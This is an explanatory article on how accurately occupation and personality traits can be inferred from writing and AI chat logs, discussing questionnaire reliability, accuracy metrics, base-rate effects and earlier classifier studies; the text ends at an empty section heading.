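# Inferring Occupation and Personality from Chat Logs: Accuracy, Methods and Privacy in Deployed Assistants

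## What it means to infer a job or a personality from text

Attribute inference means guessing a fact about a person, such as their occupation, a personality trait or their age, from text that does not state it. Researchers have built programs to do this for about two decades, mostly using essays, blogs and social media posts. Conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a newer source. People bring work documents, health questions and family quarrels to an assistant, often over many months, and the language model that answers them can also make these guesses.

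Suppose a user asks an assistant to reword a note for the night team: "Bed 4 had his second dose at six, still drowsy, daughter wants a call before nine." The request includes facts about a patient and none about the user, but most readers would conclude that the user works on a hospital ward, probably as a nurse. Some would add that the user seems careful and considerate. Readers infer the job from words like "bed" and "dose" and from general knowledge of who writes such notes. The evidence about character is much weaker, because ward staff have to write handover notes whatever they are like. Both guesses could be wrong. The user might be a care assistant, a student doing an exercise, or a nurse's husband helping her with the spelling.

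A user who writes "I'm a nurse on a surgical ward" has disclosed her job, so nobody needs to infer it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction using a woman who asks for help with a sick-leave email. She says nothing about her role, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a language model can plausibly infer all three from what it has learned about workplaces. The researchers describe two hops, in which a program first extracts the facts a user states and then derives from them conclusions the user never stated. They note that earlier privacy research sometimes calls both steps "inference". Accuracy figures can then mislead, because a test full of sentences like "I'm a nurse" only requires a program to extract stated jobs, which makes inference look easier than it is.

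### Personality as a position on a scale

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and responsibility), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (compassion and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, sadness and volatile moods). Low neuroticism is also called emotional stability. Each trait is a scale rather than a type, so everyone has a position on all five.

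A person's position on each trait comes from a questionnaire. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, introduced one that recent work on language models has used. It has 60 short statements, twelve for each trait, and the respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A copy hosted by UC San Diego includes "Is temperamental, gets emotional easily". If a statement describes the low end of a trait, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. The scorer then adds up or averages the twelve answers for each trait. Half of the statements for each trait describe the low end, so that the tendency of some people to agree with nearly any statement cancels out.

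Soto and John used three checks to test how far the result can be trusted. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the twelve answers are with one another (1 is perfect), in an internet sample of 1,000 people. They also had 110 students fill in the questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart, and compared the self-ratings of 184 people with ratings by peers.

| Trait | Alpha | Same person, eight weeks later (r) | Self and peer (r) |
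|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .88 | .84 | .69 |
| Agreeableness | .83 | .76 | .51 |
| Conscientiousness | .88 | .83 | .53 |
| Neuroticism | .90 | .81 | .63 |
| Openness | .84 | .76 | .42 |

The retest figures limit how closely any program can match questionnaire scores. In standard test theory, a program that measured a person's stable trait perfectly would correlate with a single sitting of the questionnaire only at the square root of the retest figure, which is about .89 for the average of .80. Peer ratings are probably a fairer comparison, since peers also judge from the outside. A program that reached .40 from text alone would do about as well as a peer on openness but much worse on extraversion. Agreement between people can also be lower than in this table. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* covers 30 narrower traits in four European samples, and the average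 correlation between self-ratings and another person's ratings ranged from .32 in the German sample to .47 in the Estonian one.

Questionnaires for the same traits don't agree perfectly either. The BFI-2 correlated at .92 on average with its predecessor but at .72 with the NEO PI-R, an older and much longer inventory. The BFI-2 also has 30-item and 15-item versions, but Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* recommends the full form for most studies because it is more reliable and valid. A low correlation between a program's guesses and a very short questionnaire may therefore be partly due to error in the questionnaire. *Bridging eastern and western personality frameworks*, which compares the BFI-2 with a Chinese model of personality, rightly does not treat the BFI-2 as an "error-free gold standard".

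### Occupation as an outside fact

A user's job doesn't depend on how they see themselves, and an employer or a payslip could confirm it. Jobs also have their own vocabulary. Few people outside healthcare write about second doses and night teams, so one message can reveal a user's job. Personality traits have no such vocabulary, and if they show at all, it is as tendencies over many messages, mixed up with topic, mood and the manners that a situation demands.

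Even so, someone has to decide which jobs count as the same occupation. US federal agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* (2024) that a job is the set of activities one worker performs, while an occupation groups many jobs with common tasks. For example, the job of "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" belongs to the occupation of registered nurse. The classification groups jobs mainly by the work performed, and in some cases also by skills and training. The 2018 version sorts 867 detailed occupations into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. The Bureau expects the revision now under way to be complete by the beginning of 2027 and in use from 2028.

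Guessing someone's job is much harder when a study scores guesses by detailed occupation rather than by major group. A random guess is right about 4% of the time among 23 major groups and about 0.1% of the time among 867 detailed occupations. The boundaries between groups also affect the difficulty. Nurses belong to the major group for healthcare practitioners, but the staff who assist them belong to healthcare support. The invented note about bed 4 could come from either, so "works in healthcare" would be a safe guess, but a guess at the official major group could be wrong.

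Human coders also have to infer occupations from little text. A household survey gives them a worker's occupation and a very brief description of the main duties, and in most such surveys they cannot go back and ask for more. Household surveys therefore produce less occupational detail than surveys of employers, who can describe the work at length. A program that reads chat logs often has less information than the coder, because the user may never have mentioned an occupation. When someone does two kinds of work, the official rule in most cases assigns the occupation that requires more skill, which a program could hardly guess from whichever task the user needed help with.

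### How studies measure a correct guess

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of trait predictions with the correlation, r, between predicted and measured scores. To calculate it, they express each person's two scores as standard deviations above or below the group average, multiply them, and average the products across everyone. If people with high predicted scores also tend to have high measured scores, most products are positive and r rises towards 1. If there is no relationship, r is 0.

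An r of .30 is hard to picture, but there is a way to translate it. Suppose that predicted and true scores are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The chance that the prediction puts a person on the correct side of the median is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula above can be proved geometrically. Two such scores can be treated as the projections of one randomly placed point onto two lines, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The projections fall on opposite sides of the centre only if the point lies in one of two wedges that together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the formula. For r = .30, arcsin(r) is about 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097, so the prediction is right 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

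*CL*, a statistics lesson by Karl Wuensch at East Carolina University, credits this use of the formula to the psychologist William Dunlap and lists further values: 53% for r = .10, 67% for .50, and 75% for .70. The formula can also convert accuracy to r, which helps when one study reports accuracy and another reports correlation. For example, an accuracy of 60% at telling high scorers from low ones, split at the median, corresponds to an r of about .31.

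However, it is easier to predict whether someone is above the median than whether they are in the top fifth. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) extends the calculation to other cut-offs, using an American college admission test and a military aptitude test that correlate at .767. Applicants who score above 22 on the college test, a little over the average, have an 83% chance of reaching the top half on the military test but only a 43% chance of reaching the top fifth. Finding unusually anxious or unusually trusting people means identifying something like the top fifth, with correlations much weaker than .767.

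Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are right. In *From direct scoring to cue integration*, Yang and Li (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate 374 people on the Big Five from transcripts of their spoken answers about a picture, then compared the ratings with the BFI-2. The correlation averaged .198. But R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a program that gives everyone the group average, was −.355, so giving everyone the average would have been more accurate. The 38 least agreeable participants had a mean score of 2.4 on a nine-point scale, while the model's mean rating for them was 6.8. Yang and Li had converted the questionnaire's five-point scores to nine points, and they caution that this affects how to interpret the mismatch. Even so, a study that reports only r can support claims about who is more agreeable than whom, but not about how agreeable anyone is.

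Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, is the simplest measure for jobs and for traits that a study has split into "high" and "low". It means little without a baseline, the score a trivial rule would get. If 70% of the people in a sample are students, a program that always answers "student" is 70% accurate.

Precision, recall and F1 are more informative than accuracy when the question is whether somebody belongs to one particular class, such as nurses. Precision is the share of people labelled as nurses who really are nurses. Recall is the share of real nurses whom the program labels as nurses. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows with a toy example of twenty cases that precision can fall while accuracy stays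 the same. With ten positive and ten negative cases, the classifier has an accuracy of 0.6 and a precision of 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, accuracy and recall both stay at 0.6, but precision drops to 0.33 because there are more negatives to mistake for positives, even though the classifier is no worse.

Most occupations employ far fewer than one in four workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), 6.4 million construction and extraction jobs made up 4.1% of US employment in May 2025, which implies a total of about 156 million jobs. Hospitals have about 1.9 million registered nurse jobs, roughly 56% of the national number according to Becker's Hospital Review's *41 hospital jobs ranked by pay*, so nurses are around 2% of the employed. The following example applies a hypothetical program to two groups of 10,000 people.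 The program finds 90% of nurses and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be good performance.

| | Half are nurses | 2% are nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses the program finds | 4,500 of 5,000 | 180 of 200 |
| Other people it flags | 250 of 5,000 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 27% |
| F1 | .92 | .41 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of a rule that picks the commoner class | 50% | 98% |

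In the realistic group, nearly three out of four people the program labels "nurse" are not nurses. Its accuracy has gone up, but labeling everyone "not a nurse" would be more accurate still. The share of nurses among a given assistant's users may be higher or lower than the workforce's 2%, but in either case a result from a test with equal classes does not carry over to those users.

### What the guess is scored against

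All these measures compare a guess with the ground truth, a record that the researchers treat as correct. For personality, this record is usually the writer's own answers to a questionnaire. Such a study can show that its program recovers, to some degree, how people describe themselves. If a user overestimates their own patience, the program scores well by predicting the inflated rating.

If a program's inference matches an outside record, such as an employer's file, that supports the stronger claim that the inference is true, provided the record is current and belongs to the right person. A job title from a person's own profile is weaker evidence because nobody has checked it, though most people presumably know what they do for a living.

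Often researchers have neither, so they ask annotators to read the text and judge the writer's job or personality. A program that agrees with an annotator has read the text as a person would, but both may be wrong. Suppose the nurse's husband did send the note about bed 4. The annotator and the program would both answer "nurse", and the researchers would count that as a success. Annotation can also make a program look more accurate than it is, because annotators tend to label only the cases in which they can see a clue. If researchers then drop the unlabelled cases, they remove the hard ones from the test.

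Readers' impressions of authors' personalities overlap with the authors' self-descriptions. In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of Chinese social network posts, readers rated the authors' personalities from their status updates, and the ratings correlated with the authors' own questionnaire scores on all five traits. The authors also said how they thought they came across. The average rating from several readers correlated with those answers at .28 to .30 for four traits, but only .10 for openness. For single readers, the correlations were between .06 and .17. The same program can therefore appear more or less accurate depending on whether its output is compared with the author's own answers, one annotator's rating or the average of several.

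### Who may hold the conversations

The assistant's provider has access to conversations because they pass through its servers. It may also keep notes about the user for later chats, and it typically has account details that make some inferences unnecessary. Advertisers have become involved more recently. Monteiro and colleagues point to OpenAI's introduction of advertisements that depend on the context of a conversation. The advertiser need not see the conversation, because the provider can do the matching. Monteiro and colleagues also point to outside companies whose tools an assistant can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Those companies may receive whatever the assistant includes in the request.

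Researchers obtain logs when users donate them. Monteiro and colleagues, for example, worked with the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. A court can order a company or a user to hand over conversations as evidence. An intruder who takes over an account or breaks into a server gets the text without anybody's consent. The intruder may know nothing else about the writer, and inference is most useful in that case.

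The same error rate has different consequences for these holders. An advertiser who shows nursing shoes to the 670 people flagged in the example above wastes 490 advertisements, which is probably tolerable, but an investigator who assumes that everyone flagged is a nurse is wrong about 490 people.

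## Classifiers trained to predict personality from writing

Before general language models could answer questions about a writer, researchers had to train a classifier on examples to predict personality from text. They needed texts by people who had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and the classifier could predict only the traits in that questionnaire. Psychologists and computer scientists worked this way from the late 1990s onwards. Their techniques are now mostly obsolete, but some of their results are based on data from tens of thousands of people and give a realistic idea of how well ordinary writing predicts questionnaire scores.

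### From status updates to a predicted score

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) applied the usual method on a very large scale. Their volunteers had used myPersonality, a Facebook application that let them take a Big Five questionnaire and share their status updates with researchers. The team kept about 75,000 people who were under 65, wrote in English and had posted at least 1,000 words. On average, each had written 4,129 words over 206 updates.

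The researchers turned each person's text into a list of numbers, called features, such as how often the person used the word "party". They set a random quarter of the people aside and used the rest to fit an equation for each trait:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimise

Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λΣb²

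The first term is the error, and the second penalizes large weights. With thousands of features, some rare word will by chance appear mostly in the posts of very anxious people, and without a penalty the equation would give that word far too much weight. Finally, the team applied the equation to the people they had set aside and compared the predictions with their questionnaire scores. Accuracy on the training sample would have been misleading, because an equation with enough features can fit almost anything.

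Studies in this tradition differ mainly in which features they use.

### Counting words by category

The oldest widely used features come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program built on word lists that human judges drew up. Its 2007 version has 64 categories, including articles, pronouns, family and anger. A person's score for a category is the share of their words that appear on its list, so someone who writes 4,000 words, 60 of them on the anger list, scores 1.5% for anger.

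Pennebaker and King, in *Linguistic Styles* (1999), applied LIWC to diaries, college assignments and the abstracts of psychology papers. People high in neuroticism used negative emotion words and the words "I", "me" and "my" more often. Extraverts used more positive emotion words, such as "happy" and "great", while introverts used more words that draw distinctions. The correlations were modest but fairly consistent across the three kinds of writing.

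*Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality in Conversation and Text* (Mairesse and colleagues, 2007) went beyond correlating word categories with traits and tried to predict the traits of new people. It used 2,479 essays, in which psychology students wrote whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, and recorded speech from 96 people. According to figures compiled in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues, 2021), the essay predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at only .08 for extraversion and .20 for openness, the highest of the five traits. The correlations were higher for speech, but with only 96 people, the 95% interval for extraversion runs from .13 to .49.

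Word categories work with small samples and are easy to compare between studies, but they cover only what their makers thought of. LIWC had no category for physical affection, for example, so it missed the word "hug", which an earlier study of bloggers had linked to agreeableness.

### Counting every common word and phrase

Schwartz and colleagues called their alternative the open-vocabulary approach. They counted every word, emoticon and short phrase that at least 1% of their volunteers had used, 24,530 in all. To tell phrases from accidental neighbours, they used pointwise mutual information, which Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) define in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* as

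log [p(phrase) / (p(word 1) × p(word 2) × …)]

If "happy" is one word in 1,000 and "birthday" is one in 2,000, "happy birthday" would appear by chance once in two million words. If it actually appears once in 10,000 words, it is 200 times as common as expected by chance and counts as a phrase.

The team also had a program sort the vocabulary into 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. They gave the program no psychological information. To calculate a person's use of a topic, they multiplied each word's share of the person's writing by the probability of the topic given that word, then added up the results for all words.

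Many of the words associated with each trait are unsurprising. Extraverts more often wrote "party" and "love you", while introverts wrote "computer", "reading" and "anime". People high in neuroticism wrote "depressed" and "sick of", a phrase more strongly associated with the trait than "sick" alone. Emotionally stable people mentioned the beach, church and their team. "Art", "universe" and "soul" were associated with high openness, and spellings such as "2day" and "ur" with low openness. People low in agreeableness and conscientiousness used more anger words.

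Park and colleagues then used the same application to build a model from 66,732 people and test it on 4,824 others. The table gives the correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores in these studies, in the order openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N).

| Study and features | Text | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mairesse and colleagues, mainly word lists | Student essays | .20 | .14 | .08 | .16 | .18 |
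| Schwartz and colleagues, LIWC only | Facebook | .29 | .29 | .27 | .25 | .21 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, words, phrases and topics | Facebook | .42 | .35 | .38 | .31 | .31 |
| Park and colleagues, words, phrases and topics | Facebook | .43 | .37 | .42 | .35 | .35 |

The two middle rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same people and posts and differ only in features. Open vocabulary improved predictions for every trait, and adding LIWC brought no further gain. By the median formula given earlier, a correlation of .42 means that about 64% of people are placed on the correct side of the median, compared with about 60% for .31.

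The same features identified gender correctly for 91.9% of people and predicted age at .84, so the posts were informative and the method worked, but personality was much harder to predict. Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for age and gender when they listed the words typical of each trait, but not when they fitted the predictive models. A model could therefore gain some of its accuracy on personality by detecting a writer's age or gender where these correlate with the trait.

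Open-vocabulary analysis also needs far more people. The team found no words whose use differed significantly between men and women in a sample of 50 people, seven in a sample of 500 and 1,489 in a sample of 5,000.

### Fine-tuned transformers

All of these features ignore most word order. "I never hate anyone" and "I hate everyone" both add one to the count for "hate". BERT and its variant RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, take word order into account. They convert each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers, then adjust that list layer by layer according to the words on both sides. Their developers trained them on huge amounts of general text, and other researchers can fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as essays marked "extravert" or "not extravert".

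In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) used the student essays that Mairesse and colleagues had studied to train a model that takes context into account. Accuracy on held-out text ranged from 59% for agreeableness to 64% for openness. If the scores are roughly normal, these figures correspond to correlations of about .28 and .42, close to what word counts achieved on Facebook. The two sets of texts are too different for a fair comparison, but taking context into account clearly did not make the predictions dramatically more accurate.

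The labels may be part of the problem. Piastra and Catellani (2025) point out in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* that the essays come from several years of students, who took different questionnaires. Each year's yes/no labels were based on that year's average, so the same answers could make a student an extravert in one year and an introvert in another, a difference that a classifier can't learn from the text.

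Some studies report much higher accuracy at telling high scorers from low scorers because they first drop everyone in the middle. Schwartz and colleagues got similarly high accuracy when they did the same. But they add that such a classifier is no use on new people, since one would have to know beforehand who scores in the middle.

Saeteros and colleagues focused more on which words their classifiers relied on than on accuracy. They used integrated gradients, a technique that changes a neutral input into the real text in small steps and adds up how much each word shifts the prediction along the way. Many of the influential words fit the theory, such as "homework" and "assignment" for conscientiousness, "hurt" and "wrong" for neuroticism, and "music" for openness. Others fit only in context. "Hate" was among the top words for agreeableness, and one passage the model classed as agreeable reads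 "I hate it when my parents have to put up money for me."

For extraversion, the top words were "sorority" and "college". These are presumably good clues among American students writing for a psychology class, but nearly useless for a 50-year-old accountant. The team examined only texts that the classifiers had classified correctly, so it remains unknown which words caused errors.

Job interviews resemble chats more than essays do, because the person is answering questions. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) describes InterviewBERT, which Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke developed in 2022 using more than 3 million interview transcripts. Its predictions correlated with trait scores at .37 on average and .45 for openness. The traits came from HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to a reworked Big Five, so the average isn't strictly comparable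 with those above. It is still about the same as the average Park and colleagues got from Facebook.

### When the writers state their own type

Computer scientists have often used a different dataset, from the web forum Personality Café. It contains 50 posts from each of about 8,600 people, labelled with their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI). The MBTI gives each person one of two letters on each of four dimensions, such as I for introversion or E for extraversion, and the four letters form a type such as INTJ. Many personality psychologists doubt the MBTI's validity, but classifiers tend to score higher on this dataset than on the Big Five essays.

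Saeteros and colleagues found that the words that best distinguished introverts from extraverts were type names such as "INFP" and "ENFP", because the forum's members know their types and discuss them constantly. The team replaced these names, 1.6% of all words, with a blank marker and retrained the classifiers. As a control, they hid the same proportion of words at random. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of .50.

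| MBTI dimension | Original text | Type names hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion / extraversion | .74 | .60 | .73 |
| Intuition / sensing | .74 | .57 | .75 |
| Feeling / thinking | .82 | .74 | .81 |
| Judging / perceiving | .74 | .60 | .73 |

On three of the four dimensions, more than half of the advantage over guessing came from people naming personality types. The classifiers were therefore largely detecting disclosure, and inferred only a modest amount. Plain accuracy would have hidden this. For intuition versus sensing, it fell only from 89% to 86%, because one class is much more common than the other.

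The masked figures are probably still too high, because terms from another popular typology, such as "7w6", stayed in the text, and the marker that replaced masked words became one of the strongest signs of an extravert. Feeling versus thinking remained the most reliable distinction. Words such as "love" signaled feeling and words such as "logic" signaled thinking, though people who have read about their type may also have picked up its vocabulary.

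### The average over many studies

Moreno and colleagues combined 23 studies that compared computer analysis of written language with Big Five questionnaires. The average correlations were .30 for openness, .27 for conscientiousness and extraversion, and .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism.

The studies behind these averages differ widely. For openness, individual studies ranged from .02 to .78, and the between-study variance that Moreno and colleagues report implies that a new study could land almost anywhere from −.1 to .6. Their method of averaging also gives Schwartz and colleagues' 72,000 people barely more weight than a sample of 400. This is defensible when studies differ this much, but it makes the average a poor guide to what the best method can do. The analysis also treats its estimates as independent, but Park and colleagues used data from the same application as Schwartz and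 colleagues, over nearly the same months, so many of the same people must be in both samples.

Conference papers reported higher correlations than journal articles on every trait (.50 versus .25 for openness). Studies that used their features in a trained predictive model also reported higher correlations, but Moreno and colleagues counted only four such studies. One of the four, a study of 376 people by Xianyu and colleagues, reported correlations of .58 to .78, far above every other study in the collection. A new classifier would probably not do as well.

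A second meta-analysis, Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, gives higher averages, from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. It covers pictures and other online activity as well as posts, so the .40 is not an estimate for writing alone. Predictions were more accurate when researchers combined several kinds of footprint or added demographic facts such as age. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a later update restricted to Facebook, reports that the 2018 analysis left out the results of many studies and that most of the studies it included were published before 2017.

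### Why accuracy stays low

The simplest obstacle is the amount of text. Suppose one person uses a certain word once per 1,000 words and another uses it twice, with the uses falling at random. In samples of 1,000 words, the second person has a 39% chance of not using the word more often than the first. In samples of 4,100 words, about the Facebook average, the chance falls to 15%. Informative words are often rarer than the one in this example, which is presumably why the Facebook teams excluded people with fewer than 1,000 words. Moreno and colleagues found no significant effect of text length, but they compared whole studies, which also differed in many other ways.

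Questionnaires also add error. Of the people Park and colleagues used to test their model, 48% had taken a 20-item version, with about four statements per trait. By the square-root rule given earlier, a reliability of .70 would lower a true correlation of .48 to .40. Moreno and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Pace and Brannick in which different questionnaires for the same trait correlated at .26 to .66, mostly below .50. They argue that the correlations of .26 to .30 achieved from text are not much lower. This seems generous, since the BFI-2 agrees with older inventories much more closely than those questionnaire correlations suggest.

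Predicting a reader's judgment of a writer is far easier than predicting the writer's questionnaire scores. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* reports that agreement between a trained program's scores for essays and research assistants' ratings averaged .74, slightly higher than the agreement among the assistants themselves (.69). The assistants rated the same essays that the program analysed, so everything they relied on was in the text. A questionnaire covers a person's whole life, most of which never appears in a status update.

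Some aspects of a trait also show only in certain settings. *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* (Spitzley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that neurotic people express negative emotion more freely in private than in public, while the link between extraversion and positive emotion words is stronger in public. Psychologists have long observed that any single kind of behaviour rarely correlates with a trait above .3 to .4. The best text models reach correlations at the top of that range or just above it. The range is a rule of thumb from past studies, not a mathematical limit, but it suggests that better software alone will not raise the correlation to .8.

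Applying a classifier to a different kind of text further reduces its accuracy. "Crude" may be a complaint in a student essay but a type of oil in an energy report. When Schwartz and colleagues compared their LIWC results from Facebook with those of an earlier study of bloggers, about half of the associations with openness ran in the opposite direction, so a classifier fitted to the blogs would have had the wrong sign on many of its openness weights when applied to Facebook. For the other traits, most associations agreed in direction.

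Spitzley and colleagues recorded 340 people at eight international locations playing an hour-long game in groups of five to eight. They found some features of speech associated with extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, but fewer than earlier studies had. They suggest that language style varies more in live group conversation, and that some of the earlier findings may have been false positives. They did not test a finished classifier on new material, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a different kind of text. Messages to an assistant differ again, since many consist of instructions or pasted documents. One remedy is to train a classifier on chat logs, as researchers have since done with donated ChatGPT histories.

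### Are computers better judges than friends?

The best-known claim in this field, that computers judge personality better than a person's friends do, comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study also used myPersonality volunteers. The computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own questionnaire scores at .56 on average, compared with .49 for their Facebook friends' ratings.

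The computer in that study used Facebook Likes, the pages and products that people had publicly endorsed, not the volunteers' writing. Park and colleagues did use writing and reached .35 to .43, lower than the friends' .49, though on a different sample.

The comparison also put the friends at a disadvantage. They answered ten questions, two for each trait, while the volunteers had answered 100. The computer had been fitted to thousands of other people's answers to the 100-question version, so it was optimised for the score used to judge it. Friends might well have done better with a full-length questionnaire. In Soto and John's data, where peers rated people on all 60 BFI-2 statements, agreement averaged .56 across the five traits, the same as the computer's figure.

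More recent evidence also favours people. *Digital data and personality* (2024) combines 30 samples in which people judged others, and finds correlations with self-reports from .38 for neuroticism to .57 for openness. Across 42 studies of computer predictions, the correlation was .30. The people and computers didn't judge the same individuals from the same material, so this comparison is also indirect, but it doesn't support a general claim that computers do better.

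Youyou and colleagues' second argument is harder to dismiss. Their computer's ratings predicted some outside facts, including substance use and political attitudes, better than the friends' ratings did. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, found something similar for writing. They ignored the Big Five and extracted five new dimensions directly from the words of Facebook users. These dimensions were often better than questionnaire traits at predicting income, intelligence test scores and the things people liked. A company that wants to predict what a user will buy may therefore have little reason to infer a personality score first, because it can work directly from the text.

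## Classifiers trained to predict occupation from writing

Occupation should be easier to predict than personality, because jobs have their own vocabulary and an outside record can confirm the answer. From about 2015, several research groups trained classifiers to predict occupation from tweets, blogs and forum posts, mostly using features like those in the personality studies. In one study, a classifier reached 87% precision for software engineers. In another, accuracy was only 33% across a list of occupations, but the two tests differed greatly in difficulty.

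### Predicting eight jobs from tweets

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2016), in *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation*, used about.me, a site where people collect links to their other profiles, to find Twitter users with some record of their work. They searched the site for 2,000 popular American first names, which returned 150,000 profiles, and kept people who linked to both Twitter and LinkedIn. They then dropped anyone with fewer than 2,000 English tweets or no list of skills on LinkedIn, leaving 9,800 people.

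The team used the skills on people's LinkedIn profiles to define occupations because they did not trust the industry that people enter there. Among the professors in their own department, some had chosen "Computer Science" and others "Higher Education" or "Research". A LinkedIn user's contacts can endorse skills such as JavaScript or public speaking, and the profile shows how many contacts endorsed each one. A clustering program grouped skills that tend to occur together and gave each person a weight on every cluster, so that a product manager might be 70% "manager" and 30% "programmer". The team set the number of clusters at 20, discarded those with fewer than 300 people and named the remaining eight by hand. The cluster they called "software engineer" consists mainly of MySQL, CSS, JavaScript, PHP and jQuery.

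The classifier used 92 LIWC scores, 2,000 topics and about 37,000 words and phrases from each person's tweets. Words and phrases worked best, and adding the other two helped only slightly. The team ran a separate yes/no test for each of the eight jobs, and F1 averaged .78. Software engineers were the easiest to recognise, with 87% precision and 86% recall, and office clerks were the hardest, with 73% for both.

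### Why the test was easy

In each test, half of the people had the job in question and half had other jobs. Answering "yes" for everyone would give a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of .67. The average F1 of .78 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the .73 for office clerks is only slightly better than always answering "yes".

Hu and colleagues also removed everyone without a single dominant job, which they defined as a weight above .8 on one cluster, such as software engineer. This rule would have excluded the product manager in the example above. People with mixed jobs are common and probably the hardest to classify.

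Many of the strongest words were job names. For editors and writers, the top four were "editors", "journalist", "writer" and "reporter". For designers they included "illustrator" and "designer", and for public relations "pr" and "public relations". Some of these tweets must simply state the writer's job. Saeteros and colleagues hid the names of personality types and retrained their classifiers, but Hu and colleagues did not do the same with job names, so it is unclear how much of the .78 comes from inference. The results for software engineers are better evidence of inference, because their 200 strongest words were all technical, such as "code" and "plugin", and a reader would have to infer the job from most of these.

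Office clerks had no job words near the top of their list. They wrote "my life", "woke up", "fall asleep", "semester", "studying" and "homework". Hu and colleagues conclude that clerks have a strong interest in education, but a simpler explanation is that many of them were students. The skills that define the cluster are Microsoft Office, Excel, PowerPoint, Word and customer service, which someone with little work experience might list. If so, the classifier was partly detecting students but labeling them as office clerks, because "student" was not one of its labels.

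The study also reports personality differences between occupations. It got the personality scores by running IBM Watson Personality Insights, a commercial service that infers traits from text, on the same tweets, and nobody filled in a questionnaire. In these scores, being an office clerk correlated with neuroticism at .24 and working in a start-up at −.21. Administrators were the most extraverted group (.18) and software engineers the least (−.15).

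The study therefore drew its findings about language and its findings about personality from the same tweets. Office clerks used more negative emotion words, and a program that treats such words as signs of neuroticism will rate clerks as neurotic whatever their actual personalities. Because the job labels came from a separate source, LinkedIn, the correlations are evidence that people in different jobs tweet differently, but not that a clerk would score higher than an engineer on a neuroticism questionnaire.

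### When few users have the job

As with the nurses in the earlier example, precision falls when the job is rare, so the 87% for software engineers applies only where half of the people are engineers. The false-positive rate, the share of non-engineers whom the classifier flags, does not depend on this in the same way, and one can calculate it from the published figures. When the two groups are equal in size,

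false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For software engineers, this is .86 × .13 / .87, or about 13%.

Suppose that 4% of an assistant's users are software engineers. This figure is illustrative, since the real share will differ between assistants. Among 10,000 users, the classifier would find 344 of the 400 engineers, but it would also flag about 1,234 of the 9,600 other people. Only 344 of the 1,578 people flagged, or 22%, would be engineers. The table shows the same calculation for the other jobs, assuming 4% for each.

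| Job | Precision in the test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 4% have the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 87% | 86% | 13% | 22% |
| Designer | 82% | 83% | 18% | 16% |
| Editor or writer | 81% | 79% | 19% | 15% |
| Marketing, administrator, start-up, public relations (approximate) | 78% | 75% | 21% | 13% |
| Office clerk | 73% | 73% | 27% | 10% |

A flagged user is still more than five times as likely to be an engineer as a random user, which might satisfy an advertiser. A company could also raise precision by flagging only the users about whom the classifier is most confident, but it would then miss more engineers.

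The false-positive rate could change outside the test. Nurses are presumably easy to tell from software engineers, which would lower the rate. But people who manage programmers, or write a little code as part of another job, are much harder to distinguish from engineers, and the study excluded many of them.

### Choosing one occupation from many

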